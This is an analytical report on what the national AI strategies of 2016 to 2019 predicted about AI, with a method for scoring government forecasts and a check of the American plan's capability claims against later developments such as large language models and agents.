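# What national AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 anticipated and missed

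## The first national AI strategies and the AI of their time

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals for artificial intelligence (AI), including which research to fund, which industries to favour, how many specialists to train and which dangers to guard against. Governments had funded AI research for decades, but they began to write plans this broad only in 2016. These plans always rest on beliefs about the future. A ministry that decides in 2017 how many specialists the country needs by 2025 has also assumed, explicitly or not, roughly what AI will be able to do by then. By December 2026, enough had happened to check many of those beliefs.

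Analysts define "national AI strategy" differently. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), counted only coordinated policies with a clear objective of maximising the benefits of AI and minimising its drawbacks. It found 18 strategies by November 2018 and left out the United States because the federal government funded research and removed regulatory barriers without an overarching plan. The AI Index (2021), a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University, required only a policy document that aimed to support AI and maximise its benefits for society. By that looser definition, the United States had a strategy from 2019.

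Which country came first depends partly on what counts as a national AI strategy and partly on who is making the claim. Dutton and the AI Index both name Canada, in March 2017 (CIFAR, which published Dutton's survey, also runs the Canadian strategy). But the White House had already released two reports together in October 2016: the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a broad survey, and the same council's research plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, released on 12 October. In the 2019 update of that plan, the council called its earlier work "prescient" and observed that other countries had followed suit. China has an even earlier claim. Its *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation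 Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates from May 2016, though it was part of a wider campaign for internet business.

Governments published AI plans in quick succession after October 2016. The White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. Canada, Japan, China and the United Arab Emirates published plans in 2017; France, Britain, India, Germany and the European Union in 2018; and Singapore and South Korea in 2019. Dutton remarked that governments had never before released national plans for the same technology at nearly the same time.

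### What prompted them

Progress came first in the laboratory. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a person. The National Science and Technology Council reported these figures and added that the pace had surprised AI experts. Most of the gain came from deep learning, which uses large networks of simple computing units and became the contest's dominant method in 2012.

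In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. The White House announced its new AI subcommittee seven weeks later. The timing alone does not prove that the two events were connected, but the National Science and Technology Council put Go last on its list of tasks on which machines had overtaken people, and thought such milestones were arriving faster.

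The third cause was competition with other governments. The American research plan included counts of scientific papers on deep learning, in which the United States no longer led. China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its plan and portrayed the developed countries as already racing to issue strategies, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy. A presidential order titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* backed the 2019 update to the American plan.

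It is easy to overstate the role of international competition in the Chinese plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives three readings of the plan, and only Elsa Kania's puts competition at the centre. Rogier Creemers took the plan as mostly a response to problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country and traffic in its largest cities. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to a science ministry that was losing influence and needed a cause. These readings are compatible, and they matter if the plan is treated as a prediction, because a ministry seeking a budget has reasons to write down large numbers that have little to do with what it expects.

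### The core set

To keep the test fair, this report uses the same core set of twenty documents for every question. They come from eleven countries and the European Union. An official report or action plan counts as a strategy if it served as the government's plan for AI or as the groundwork for one.

| Government | Document | Date | Author | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Survey with recommendations |
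| United States | *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Research plan |
| United States | *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | December 2016 | White House economic and science offices | Economic report |
| United States | *National AI R&D Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* | June 2019 | Select Committee on AI | Research plan |
| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | March 2017 | Federal government, through CIFAR | Funding programme |
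| Japan | Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy | 2017 | Strategic Council for AI Technology | Plan in three phases |
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | State Council | Long-range plan with targets |
| China | Three-Year Action Plan, 2018–2020 | December 2017 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Action plan with technical targets |
| United Arab Emirates | UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence | 2017 | Federal government | Guiding document |
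| United Kingdom | *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* | October 2017 | Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti | Independent review for the government |
| United Kingdom | Industrial Strategy | 2017 | Government | Policy paper on the whole economy |
| United Kingdom | AI Sector Deal | April 2018 | Business and digital ministries | Agreement with industry, with funding |
| United Kingdom | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* | 2018 | House of Lords committee | Parliamentary report |
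| France | *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* | March 2018 | Cédric Villani's mission | Report for the prime minister |
| European Union | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | April 2018 | European Commission | Policy statement |
| European Union | Coordinated Plan on AI | December 2018 | European Commission, with member states | Joint plan |
| India | National Strategy for AI (#AIforAll) | 2018 | NITI Aayog, the government's think tank | Strategy paper |
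| Germany | Federal AI strategy | 2018 | Three federal ministries | Strategy with funding |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy | November 2019 | Smart Nation and Digital Government Office | Strategy built on five projects |
| South Korea | National Strategy for AI | 2019 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Strategy with funding |

The years for Japan, the Emirates, India, Germany and South Korea come from the AI Index, and the month for Singapore comes from Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*. South Korea had already announced a programme worth nearly US$2 billion, which Dutton counted in 2018, so its 2019 document was not its first.

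Two of the British documents came from outside the government. The House of Lords report is the work of a parliamentary committee, which advises and criticises the government, so any foresight in it belongs to Parliament. *National strategies*, Ca' Foscari University of Venice's catalogue of European documents, nevertheless lists it next to the Sector Deal as if the two were the same kind of document. Ministers had asked for the other document, the Hall-Pesenti review, and they included many of its 18 recommendations in the Sector Deal six months later.

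### How the AI of 2016 worked

For older AI programs, programmers asked an expert, such as a doctor, what rules they used and turned those rules into code. In machine learning, the computer instead finds a rule that fits a set of examples. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated this with a company that wants to detect fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins that people have labeled honest or fraudulent in hindsight. It sets some aside for testing and uses the rest as training data, the examples from which the system learns. It then chooses a model, a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, which the council compared to knobs on the front of a box. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The company then uses the examples it set aside to check whether the rule also works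 on new cases.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses a network of simple units arranged in layers. In a network that recognises pictures, units in the first layer might respond to simple patterns in the raw image, units in the second to patterns made up of those patterns, and so on, sometimes through more than a hundred layers. The idea was old, but more data and faster computers allowed much larger networks, with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and these worked far better than some experts had expected. The council called this the main cause of the enthusiasm at the time.

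The strategies also repeatedly use the terms narrow AI and general AI. Narrow AI means a system for one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising images. General AI (also AGI, or human-level AI) means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and in 2016 it existed only as an idea. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two. It explained that each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to extend one solution to general use.

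AI has since produced the general-purpose model, which does not clearly fit either term, "narrow" or "general". It is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of ordinary writing. This needs no human labels, because each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next. The same model can then translate, summarise, write software or answer questions. The phrase "general-purpose" was already in use by the end of the period. The American update of 2019 lists research on "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among its long-term investments, as a scientific goal.

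### What it could and could not do

The National Science and Technology Council listed the years when machines first beat people at various tasks: chess in 1997, television trivia in 2011, Atari video games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. The list is a fair record of the period, but the "human" score for image recognition came from a blog post by a researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who had labelled test pictures himself. Each result showed only that a machine did better than people on a particular test, and sometimes very few people were compared.

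The same pages also describe AI's weaknesses. Image recognition relied on people to label thousands of examples, while a person can often learn a new thing from a few. Most vision systems had trouble with crowded scenes of overlapping objects, which are easy for a child. The council added in its companion survey that machine translation had become usable only in the last several years and was by no means fluent. It also said that an image system could mistake what looked like random noise for an object with high confidence, and that nobody could usually extract a simple explanation of why a trained model worked. In one of the council's examples, a program that judged whether images of lymph node cells showed cancer erred 7.5 percent of the time and a pathologist 3.5 percent; together they erred 0.5 percent of the time. For a reader in 2016, this was good evidence that AI would mostly assist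 skilled people.

Open-ended conversation was hardly among AI's achievements at the time. Phones could take dictation and call centres could route a spoken request, but the American research plan mentions "natural communication with people" only as something engineers might build if a possible "third wave" of AI succeeded. The Chinese industry ministry treated dialogue as a feature of voice products. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of its action plan, the measure of success is how often a system correctly recognises what the user intends, a much narrower ability than conversing on any subject. The State Council looked further ahead, calling for research on models with language understanding "at the core" and listing unsupervised learning (learning without labels) among the hard problems to solve. It is less clear whether this anticipated the language models that followed, since the same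 list also contains swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and much else.

### Plans that describe the future and plans that hand out money

Some of these twenty documents offer more to test than others. Of the 2018 strategies, Dutton classed nine as having specific policies and funding, and nine as guiding documents that set out objectives for later. A government can fund AI generously without writing anything about where AI is going, but funding and description can also go together. France announced €1.5 billion alongside Villani's report, which runs to 154 pages by Tjondronegoro's count.

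Canada came close to doing that. The Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposed $125 million for the strategy, which CIFAR would deliver. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives four goals, including more outstanding researchers and graduates, and connected centres of scientific excellence. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the first five years of funding went to research chairs, training, and institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Checking that the institutes opened tests whether Canada carried out its programme, but reveals almost nothing about whether Canadian officials saw the next decade clearly. The programme's only clear assumption about the future, which it leaves unstated, is that talented researchers would be worth having.

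The American documents of 2016 are at the other extreme. The survey gives a view of when general AI might arrive, and the research plan has a paragraph listing its assumptions: that AI will grow more sophisticated and widespread, that industry will invest more in it but neglect some important research, and that demand for experts will rise. China's two plans contain many numerical targets with dates. For instance, the industry ministry wanted translation between Chinese and English to be more than 85 percent accurate by 2020. But Creemers warned that the State Council had included some passages in its plan to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, so not every line reflects what somebody believed.

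Because of this unevenness, a gap means more in some documents than in others. The American survey was meant to describe the state of AI and the questions it raised for public policy, so the absence of a large development is some evidence that officials did not see it coming. The same absence from a five-page funding programme is hardly evidence of that.

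## How to turn a strategy into claims that can be scored

Two readers can disagree in good faith about whether the same strategy foresaw the past ten years, because each picks different sentences and reads them more or less generously. Following fixed steps in order makes such disagreement less likely. Researchers who score old forecasts have already worked out most of these steps. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the method in the most detail. The study, done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, scored predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000.

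### The procedure

1. Choose the documents before looking at outcomes. Otherwise the scorer will reach for famous successes and embarrassing failures. Nobody choosing in 2026 can forget the past ten years, so the protection has to come from a rule that ignores results. For the core set, the rule is the kind of document and its date. A different twenty documents might still score somewhat differently.
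2. Extract every statement about the future in its exact words, including the dull ones and those in forewords and covering letters. Mullins took 769 statements from the 16 documents.
3. Sort each statement as a forecast, a target, an assumption or a borrowed forecast. Omissions need a separate list, since they are not in the text. The scorer writes down the developments that mattered later and checks every document against the same list.
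4. Write a resolution rule for each claim, which says what evidence would settle it and by what date. Vague words need one meaning that holds for all documents. Mullins kept a lexicon for this and threw out eight statements, some because they hung on words such as "perhaps".
5. Grade the claim by that rule. Mullins looked for two independent sources for each verdict and recorded, on a five-point scale, how much interpretation the verdict had needed.
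6. Give the words, the rule and the evidence to a second reader, who grades without seeing the first reader's answer. If the two disagree, the rule was probably ambiguous and needs rewriting. Mullins had a senior analyst check each result, which catches mistakes but is a weaker test than a blind second grading. Grades from a single reader, like those for the core set, are provisional.

Five grades cover the possible results.

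| Grade | When a claim gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Hit | The event happened, or the figure came true, as the rule required |
| Partial hit | A substantial part came true, or the result fell just short |
| Miss | Neither of these. The scorer adds "too early" if the document expected the event sooner than it came, "too late" if the event came sooner than the document expected, and "too high" or "too low" for figures |
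| Not yet due | The period is still running and nothing has settled the claim |
| Cannot be scored | No fair rule fits the wording, or nobody has collected the evidence |

Timing needs its own rule. Mullins allowed a margin of 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, allows no margin. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later it graded this a miss, and it kept that grade after the prediction came true. For the core set, the deadline is the date in the document, and an event that comes late but within Mullins's margin counts as a partial hit.

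### What each kind of statement can show

Only forecasts test foresight directly, because they say what will happen whatever the government does.

Targets are harder to interpret, because a ministry can meet one through effort, luck or a loose definition. Whether a developer meets China's 85 percent target for machine translation, for instance, depends heavily on which sentences are in the test and who marks them. A missed target is just as ambiguous, since the money may have run out. But a target does show roughly what the government thought was feasible, and a scorer can compare that with what the best systems were achieving at the time.

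In *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for US intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts have to state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, and should explain what follows if it proves wrong. Governments have no such duty when they write strategies, so the scorer often has to reconstruct what a plan assumed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, think it legitimate to reconstruct even assumptions an author was unaware of, but warn against phrasing them to suit one side. A simple check is to ask whether the plan would still make sense if the assumption were false.

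Mullins dropped the Brundtland report on sustainable development because it cited other people's forecasts and made none of its own. For AI strategies, it is better to keep borrowed forecasts and grade them separately, because a government that bases a budget on a consultancy's figure has chosen whom to believe, and the grade measures how good that choice was.

An omission counts against a strategy only if public evidence pointed to the development when the strategy was written. The scorer should be able to name a dated paper, product or piece of testimony that its writers could have known about. Without this condition, every strategy would fail, because none described AI as it is in 2026.

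### A worked example: the White House letter of 2016

The 2016 survey by the National Science and Technology Council opens with a letter signed by John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. The letter's first paragraph contains several kinds of claim. It repeats experts' forecast of continued rapid progress in specialised AI. It predicts that machines will overtake people on "more and more tasks", which has come true but had no date or number and would have been hard to get wrong. It also makes a forecast with a time period and a probability expressed in words: machines are "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or above that of humans in the next 20 years.

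Scoring the last claim requires turning "very unlikely" into a number. The directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), already in force when Holdren and Smith wrote, sets the phrase at 5 to 20 percent. It binds only the intelligence agencies. ODNI had a seat on the subcommittee that wrote the survey, but nothing in the letter suggests that Holdren and Smith had the scale in mind. Ordinary readers do not reliably share it either. Moore (2026) cites a 2019 *PLOS ONE* experiment in which readers' interpretations matched the official scale 32 percent of the time, and 66 percent when the text printed the numbers beside the words. The range is still a reasonable translation, and a scorer should carry the whole range through the calculation.

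The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

| Probability read into the letter | Score if human-level AI arrives in time | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the gap encourages forecasters to state their true estimate. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so nobody gains by overstating or understating the chance. The table also shows how much the translation matters. Reading the letter as 5 percent rather than 20 percent makes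 its score much worse if it is wrong and only slightly better if it is right. The higher reading scores better on average if the true chance was above 12.5 percent.

Writing the resolution rule takes more work than the arithmetic. The usual definition of general AI is close to the letter's wording, but it leaves open whether a machine has to match an ordinary adult or a leading expert, and whether a system that proves theorems but fails at a puzzle a child can do would count. A strict rule would use the ordinary adult as its standard, exclude physical work (the letter is about intelligence) and require that the system not fall clearly short in any broad class of mental task. Under a looser rule that allowed such failures, a scorer could argue that the event has already happened.

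Under the strict rule the claim is not yet due, because it runs for twenty years, until 12 October 2036. As with any claim that something will not happen, the scorer can record a hit only when the full period ends, but can record a miss sooner. If a machine met the standard in 2029, for example, the scorer could record the outcome that day and mark it "too late".

The forecast can be partly assessed now, halfway through its 20 years. Suppose that Holdren and Smith meant 10 percent and thought human-level AI equally likely to arrive in any year if it had not arrived already. After ten years without it, and with no other new evidence, they should now put the chance for the remaining ten at about 5 percent. (The same calculation gives 3 percent for a starting figure of 5, and 11 percent for a starting figure of 20.) Anyone who now thinks the chance is much higher believes that the evidence since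 2016 counts against the letter's forecast. They can also calculate a provisional score. If *q* is today's best estimate of the probability that human-level AI will arrive by October 2036, the 10 percent forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.01 + 0.8*q*. If *q* is above 30 percent, that is worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast made in 2016 would score.

Even in 2036, one outcome will not show whether the letter's forecast was good, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Brier scores become informative when averaged over many forecasts, and national strategies contain very few probabilities. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, calls the Brier score inappropriate for texts that state no probabilities. We therefore have to use the five grades to score most of the core set.

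### What earlier scorings found

The largest exercise of this kind is a review that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed for the US defense department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon were related to accuracy at a statistically significant level. Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. In a related journal article, Fye (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts from government documents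 took more interpretation to score but came true about as often as others.

Mullins, who had also led the Tauri review, ran the 2018 study as a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Of the 435 that the team could verify, 152 succeeded, or 35 percent. Technology forecasts did slightly better, at 47 of 128, and economic forecasts did worst, at 17 of 91, which is relevant when a strategy gives a figure for growth. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded far less often (16 percent) than those that extrapolated numerical trends (48 percent). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, a research institute, and the low rate may reflect flaws in that report.

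Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because most of the predicted dates have not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI comparable to a human. Armstrong, working alone, converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the source gave a range. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts' dates, and a similar share of the non-experts', were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

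That conclusion rested on a mistake in a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts, and the mathematician I. J. Good appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, which AI Impacts could find only because they had published their data. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on general AI placed its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers, so who makes the prediction does seem to matter. The correction does not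 change the wide spread of dates, which did not depend on the labels.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked 30 years or more ahead. Its percentages leave out ambiguous cases, which the last column here includes.

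| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, without ambiguous cases | Share right of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine" but admits that no benchmark exists for that judgment. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was defending the value of long-range forecasts about AI. Luu, who scored a different group of futurists, judged them much more harshly. Admirers credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on a list of his predictions, but Luu checked the same list and found 7 percent.

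Other scorings fall in between. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of predictions Kurzweil had written in 1999. According to Karnofsky, they found 52 percent of the predictions flatly false, while an earlier assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 found about as many right as wrong. *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, has been scored at least twice. One scoring counted about 45 percent of 100 forecasts as correct, and Mullins counted 12 of 32. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* breaks down the 100 forecasts by field and finds about 80 percent correct in computing and communication, against half or less in every other field. Fye also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why.

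### Where scoring goes wrong

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. In scoring, it can make an omission look like negligence and old language sound sillier than it was. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised it had come true under another name. The best protection is to write the resolution rule from the text alone and look up the outcome afterwards. For omissions, the scorer has to argue from sources that carry a date.

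Generous reading is the opposite fault, and it probably accounts for much of the gap between 86 and 7 percent. It is more likely when the text is vague. The RAND report of 1964 predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon. Armies had used the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they must be misreading the forecast. A scorer also has to read the whole document, because an author who predicts both outcomes could otherwise get credit whichever one happens. Karnofsky admired Heinlein's prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another passage in which Heinlein predicted that the cold would be conquered.

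A high hit rate may also just mean that the claims were easy. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent and explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions, often by taking the other side of somebody else's bad bet. Arb dealt with this by rating difficulty from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On claims rated 4 or 5, Asimov's hit rate held up, with 10 right and 11 wrong, but Heinlein's fell, with 1 right and 16 wrong. Strategies are full of claims at the bottom of this scale, such as that AI will spread to more industries. Academic papers make them too. In *Seven years of AI research*, Crick looks back at a 2019 paper that he co-wrote and finds that its view of AI as a challenge for society as well as for engineers "has held", though it is hard to think what could have refuted it. His finding that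 the paper did not fully anticipate how fast AI would move from specialist systems into everyday work is more useful.

Correlated claims make a small amount of evidence look large. If a strategy gives figures for growth, jobs and exports, all from one consultancy's model, they will tend to be right or wrong together. When *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent claims. Twenty claims with a correlation of only 0.2 are worth about four independent ones. The same applies across documents, because those in the core set drew on one another and often on the same few reports. If all twenty documents missed the same development, that would be much closer to one failure than to twenty.

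A second reader helps against generous reading but less against hindsight, because they have lived through the same decade. Software could make second readings easier to get. Spicer gave an Asimov article to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those the same grade as Arb did. Hindsight can affect such a model's grades too, because its training data include the outcomes.

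### The objection that strategies are not forecasts

Some scholars would say that scoring a strategy's claims misunderstands what a strategy is for. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) summarizes the view of Bareis and Katzenbach, who in 2022 described national AI strategies as performative politics, in which the stories governments tell about AI help to bring particular versions of it into being. On this view, a minister who announces that AI will transform the economy is recruiting investors, students and other ministries, not making a forecast to be marked right or wrong.

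A score applies only to what a strategy document says, so we cannot use it to infer what its writers privately believed. A government can also make some of its own statements come true, so targets and forecasts need separate grades.

But a plan meant to mobilise people can still send them towards the wrong goal. If a country trains thousands of specialists for a kind of AI that is obsolete when they graduate, they are worse off whether the plan was a prediction or a rallying cry. Governments also have more influence over some outcomes than others. Canada could make sure that three research institutes opened, but it could not decide in what year machines would hold a conversation. The claims that test foresight best are therefore those about outcomes the government could influence least, and a scorer can note the degree of influence beside each grade. These notes would also help test Bareis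 and Katzenbach's view that strategies help to create the futures they describe. If they are right, claims about outcomes within a government's influence should have come true more often than equally difficult claims about outcomes outside it.

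## What the strategies expected AI to be able to do

Governments have less influence over whether a machine can summarise a document or draft a legal argument than over most other outcomes. The National Science and Technology Council made many claims about such abilities in the part of its October 2016 research plan that sets out a "hopeful vision" of AI in factories, schools, courts and laboratories.

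Almost all of these sentences use "can", "could" or "may", and none has a date. "AI can enable real-time spoken multi-lingual translation" might mean that a laboratory had already managed it, or that everyone would one day carry a translator. A workable rule is to read each sentence as claiming that by October 2026 people outside a laboratory could use a system that did the task well enough to be useful. The choice of ten years is defensible because the council thought long-term research might pay off in five years, ten years or more. The rule is generous, and a scorer as strict as Mullins might exclude the statements that rely on "may".

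### Five uses of AI in the American plan

The council expected software to condense the results of several searches into one text. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the public usable summaries of almost any document. In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat summarising as a routine ability and count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems. The council's prediction was correct, although the summaries still sometimes contain false statements.

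The council was also right about live spoken translation, but this was an easy prediction because early versions already existed. Its footnote cites a 2008 paper on mobile phone translation for travellers, and Microsoft had offered a preview of spoken translation in Skype, its calling service, since December 2014. Translation quality and the number of languages later increased a great deal, and Apple added live translation to its earphones in 2025.

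There was already striking evidence that software could work as a personal tutor. In its companion survey, the National Science and Technology Council described a "digital tutor" that DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, had sponsored for the Navy. Recruits who used it to learn how to run computer systems often outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience. But such tutors were expensive, and nobody had a repeatable method for making a good one. General-purpose models avoided that obstacle, because the same chatbot can explain algebra and French grammar. The research plan also envisioned automated tutoring that was "universally available", which has only partly happened. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

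In the boldest of the five claims, the council wrote that tools for finding evidence "may even formulate legal arguments with increasing sophistication". By 2023, chatbots could draft such arguments on request. In June of that year, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The output was plausible enough to mislead lawyers but not reliable enough for them to trust, and invented citations were still a known fault in early 2026. The claim still counts as a hit because it was about formulating arguments, not getting them right.

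The last claim was that AI would help scientists and engineers read publications, generate testable hypotheses and engineer new software. It was right about both science and software. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, released a preview of its Copilot assistant in 2021. It is less clear how much such assistants help. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which programmers finished certain tasks 20 to 30 percent faster, and another in which experienced programmers became 19 percent slower on complex tasks while believing that they had sped up. In science, researchers now use AI to suggest hypotheses and troubleshoot laboratory problems. Under human guidance, AI systems have also designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests and found algorithms more efficient than ones people had used for years.

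The four hits and one partial hit are less impressive than they look, because the council's footnotes show that these were old ambitions that people were already working on. The council cited a paper from 2000 for summaries, a 2009 article called "The Automation of Science" for hypotheses and software, and a history of 25 years of research on AI and law for legal arguments. On Arb's scale of difficulty, where 3 means speculative but on trend, most of the five would get a 2 or a 3.

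It was harder to foresee that a single system would do all of this. The plan puts summarising under personal services, legal argument under law and software under science, each with its own research literature. Nothing in this layout suggests that one solution might work for all three.

### How one model came to do all five

The common solution began with a task that sounds trivial, which is guessing the next word.

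A developer first collects an enormous amount of text from across the internet, then filters it and removes duplicates. A neural network reads a stretch of this text and gives a probability to every word (or part of a word) that might come next. Training then penalises it according to the probability *p* it gave to the word that actually followed:

penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right word a 50 percent chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 percent chance. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Most of these networks are transformers, a design with an "attention" mechanism that picks out which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised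 chips.

Training a network to guess the next word can lead to something like legal drafting because the text people have written contains examples of many tasks. The internet has articles followed by summaries, English pages with French versions, programs with comments explaining what they do, and exam questions with worked answers. A network that has learned something about how to summarise, translate or program will guess the next word in such passages better than one that hasn't, so training can teach these skills without anyone listing the tasks in advance.

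Small networks mostly pick up spelling, grammar and common phrases. Developers found that larger networks, trained on more text with more computing power, kept getting better at prediction and could do more tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the user's request. The American plan had listed learning from a few examples as something people could do and AI systems could not.

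After pre-training, a model is awkward to use because it only continues text. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore tune it by training it further on examples of good answers, then having people compare its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result, developers also reward the model for correct solutions. This tuning turned text predictors into systems that follow instructions, and ChatGPT brought such systems to a mass audience.

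Developers later trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This helped most in mathematics, science and programming. They also connected models to web browsers, memory and other software. The result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 2026, an agent given a bug report can search the code, edit it, run the tests and try again if they fail.

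### What the American plans assumed about method

Three statements about method in the American documents look very different after this history. Two of them accurately described the AI of 2016, but they also served as assumptions behind the council's advice about what to fund and what to expect.

The first assumption was that a solution to one narrow problem could not be extended to general use. In its survey, the National Science and Technology Council warned that it was "tempting but incorrect" to infer much broader abilities from success at one task. This was sound advice about AlphaGo, which nobody has extended to unrelated work such as law. As an assumption about the next ten years, it was wrong, because broader abilities came much sooner than the council expected. Predicting text was also a narrow task, but the text contained traces of nearly every other task that people write about.

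The National Science and Technology Council came close to the right question in the research plan. It observed that building a separate solution for every application "does not scale", and asked researchers to compare general systems with large collections of specialised ones. But it was discussing how people and machines should work together, and did not apply this idea to its account of AI itself.

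The second statement was that image recognition depended on people to label thousands of examples. Developers have since trained image models on pictures from the web and the captions that already accompany them. But Bengio and colleagues note that preparing data and some kinds of tuning still take a great deal of human labelling. The assumption was partly right, and it did little harm because the council wanted to reduce the dependence on labels. It asked for research on learning from little data, and on programs that refer only uncertain cases to an expert.

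The third statement was explicitly about the future. The council divided the history of AI into waves, the first based on hand-written rules and the second on learning from data. It thought a "possible third wave" was beginning, in which systems would build explanatory models of things in the real world. These models might give a system "meaning" or "understanding", which might let it handle new tasks, apply past experience to unfamiliar problems and communicate naturally with people.

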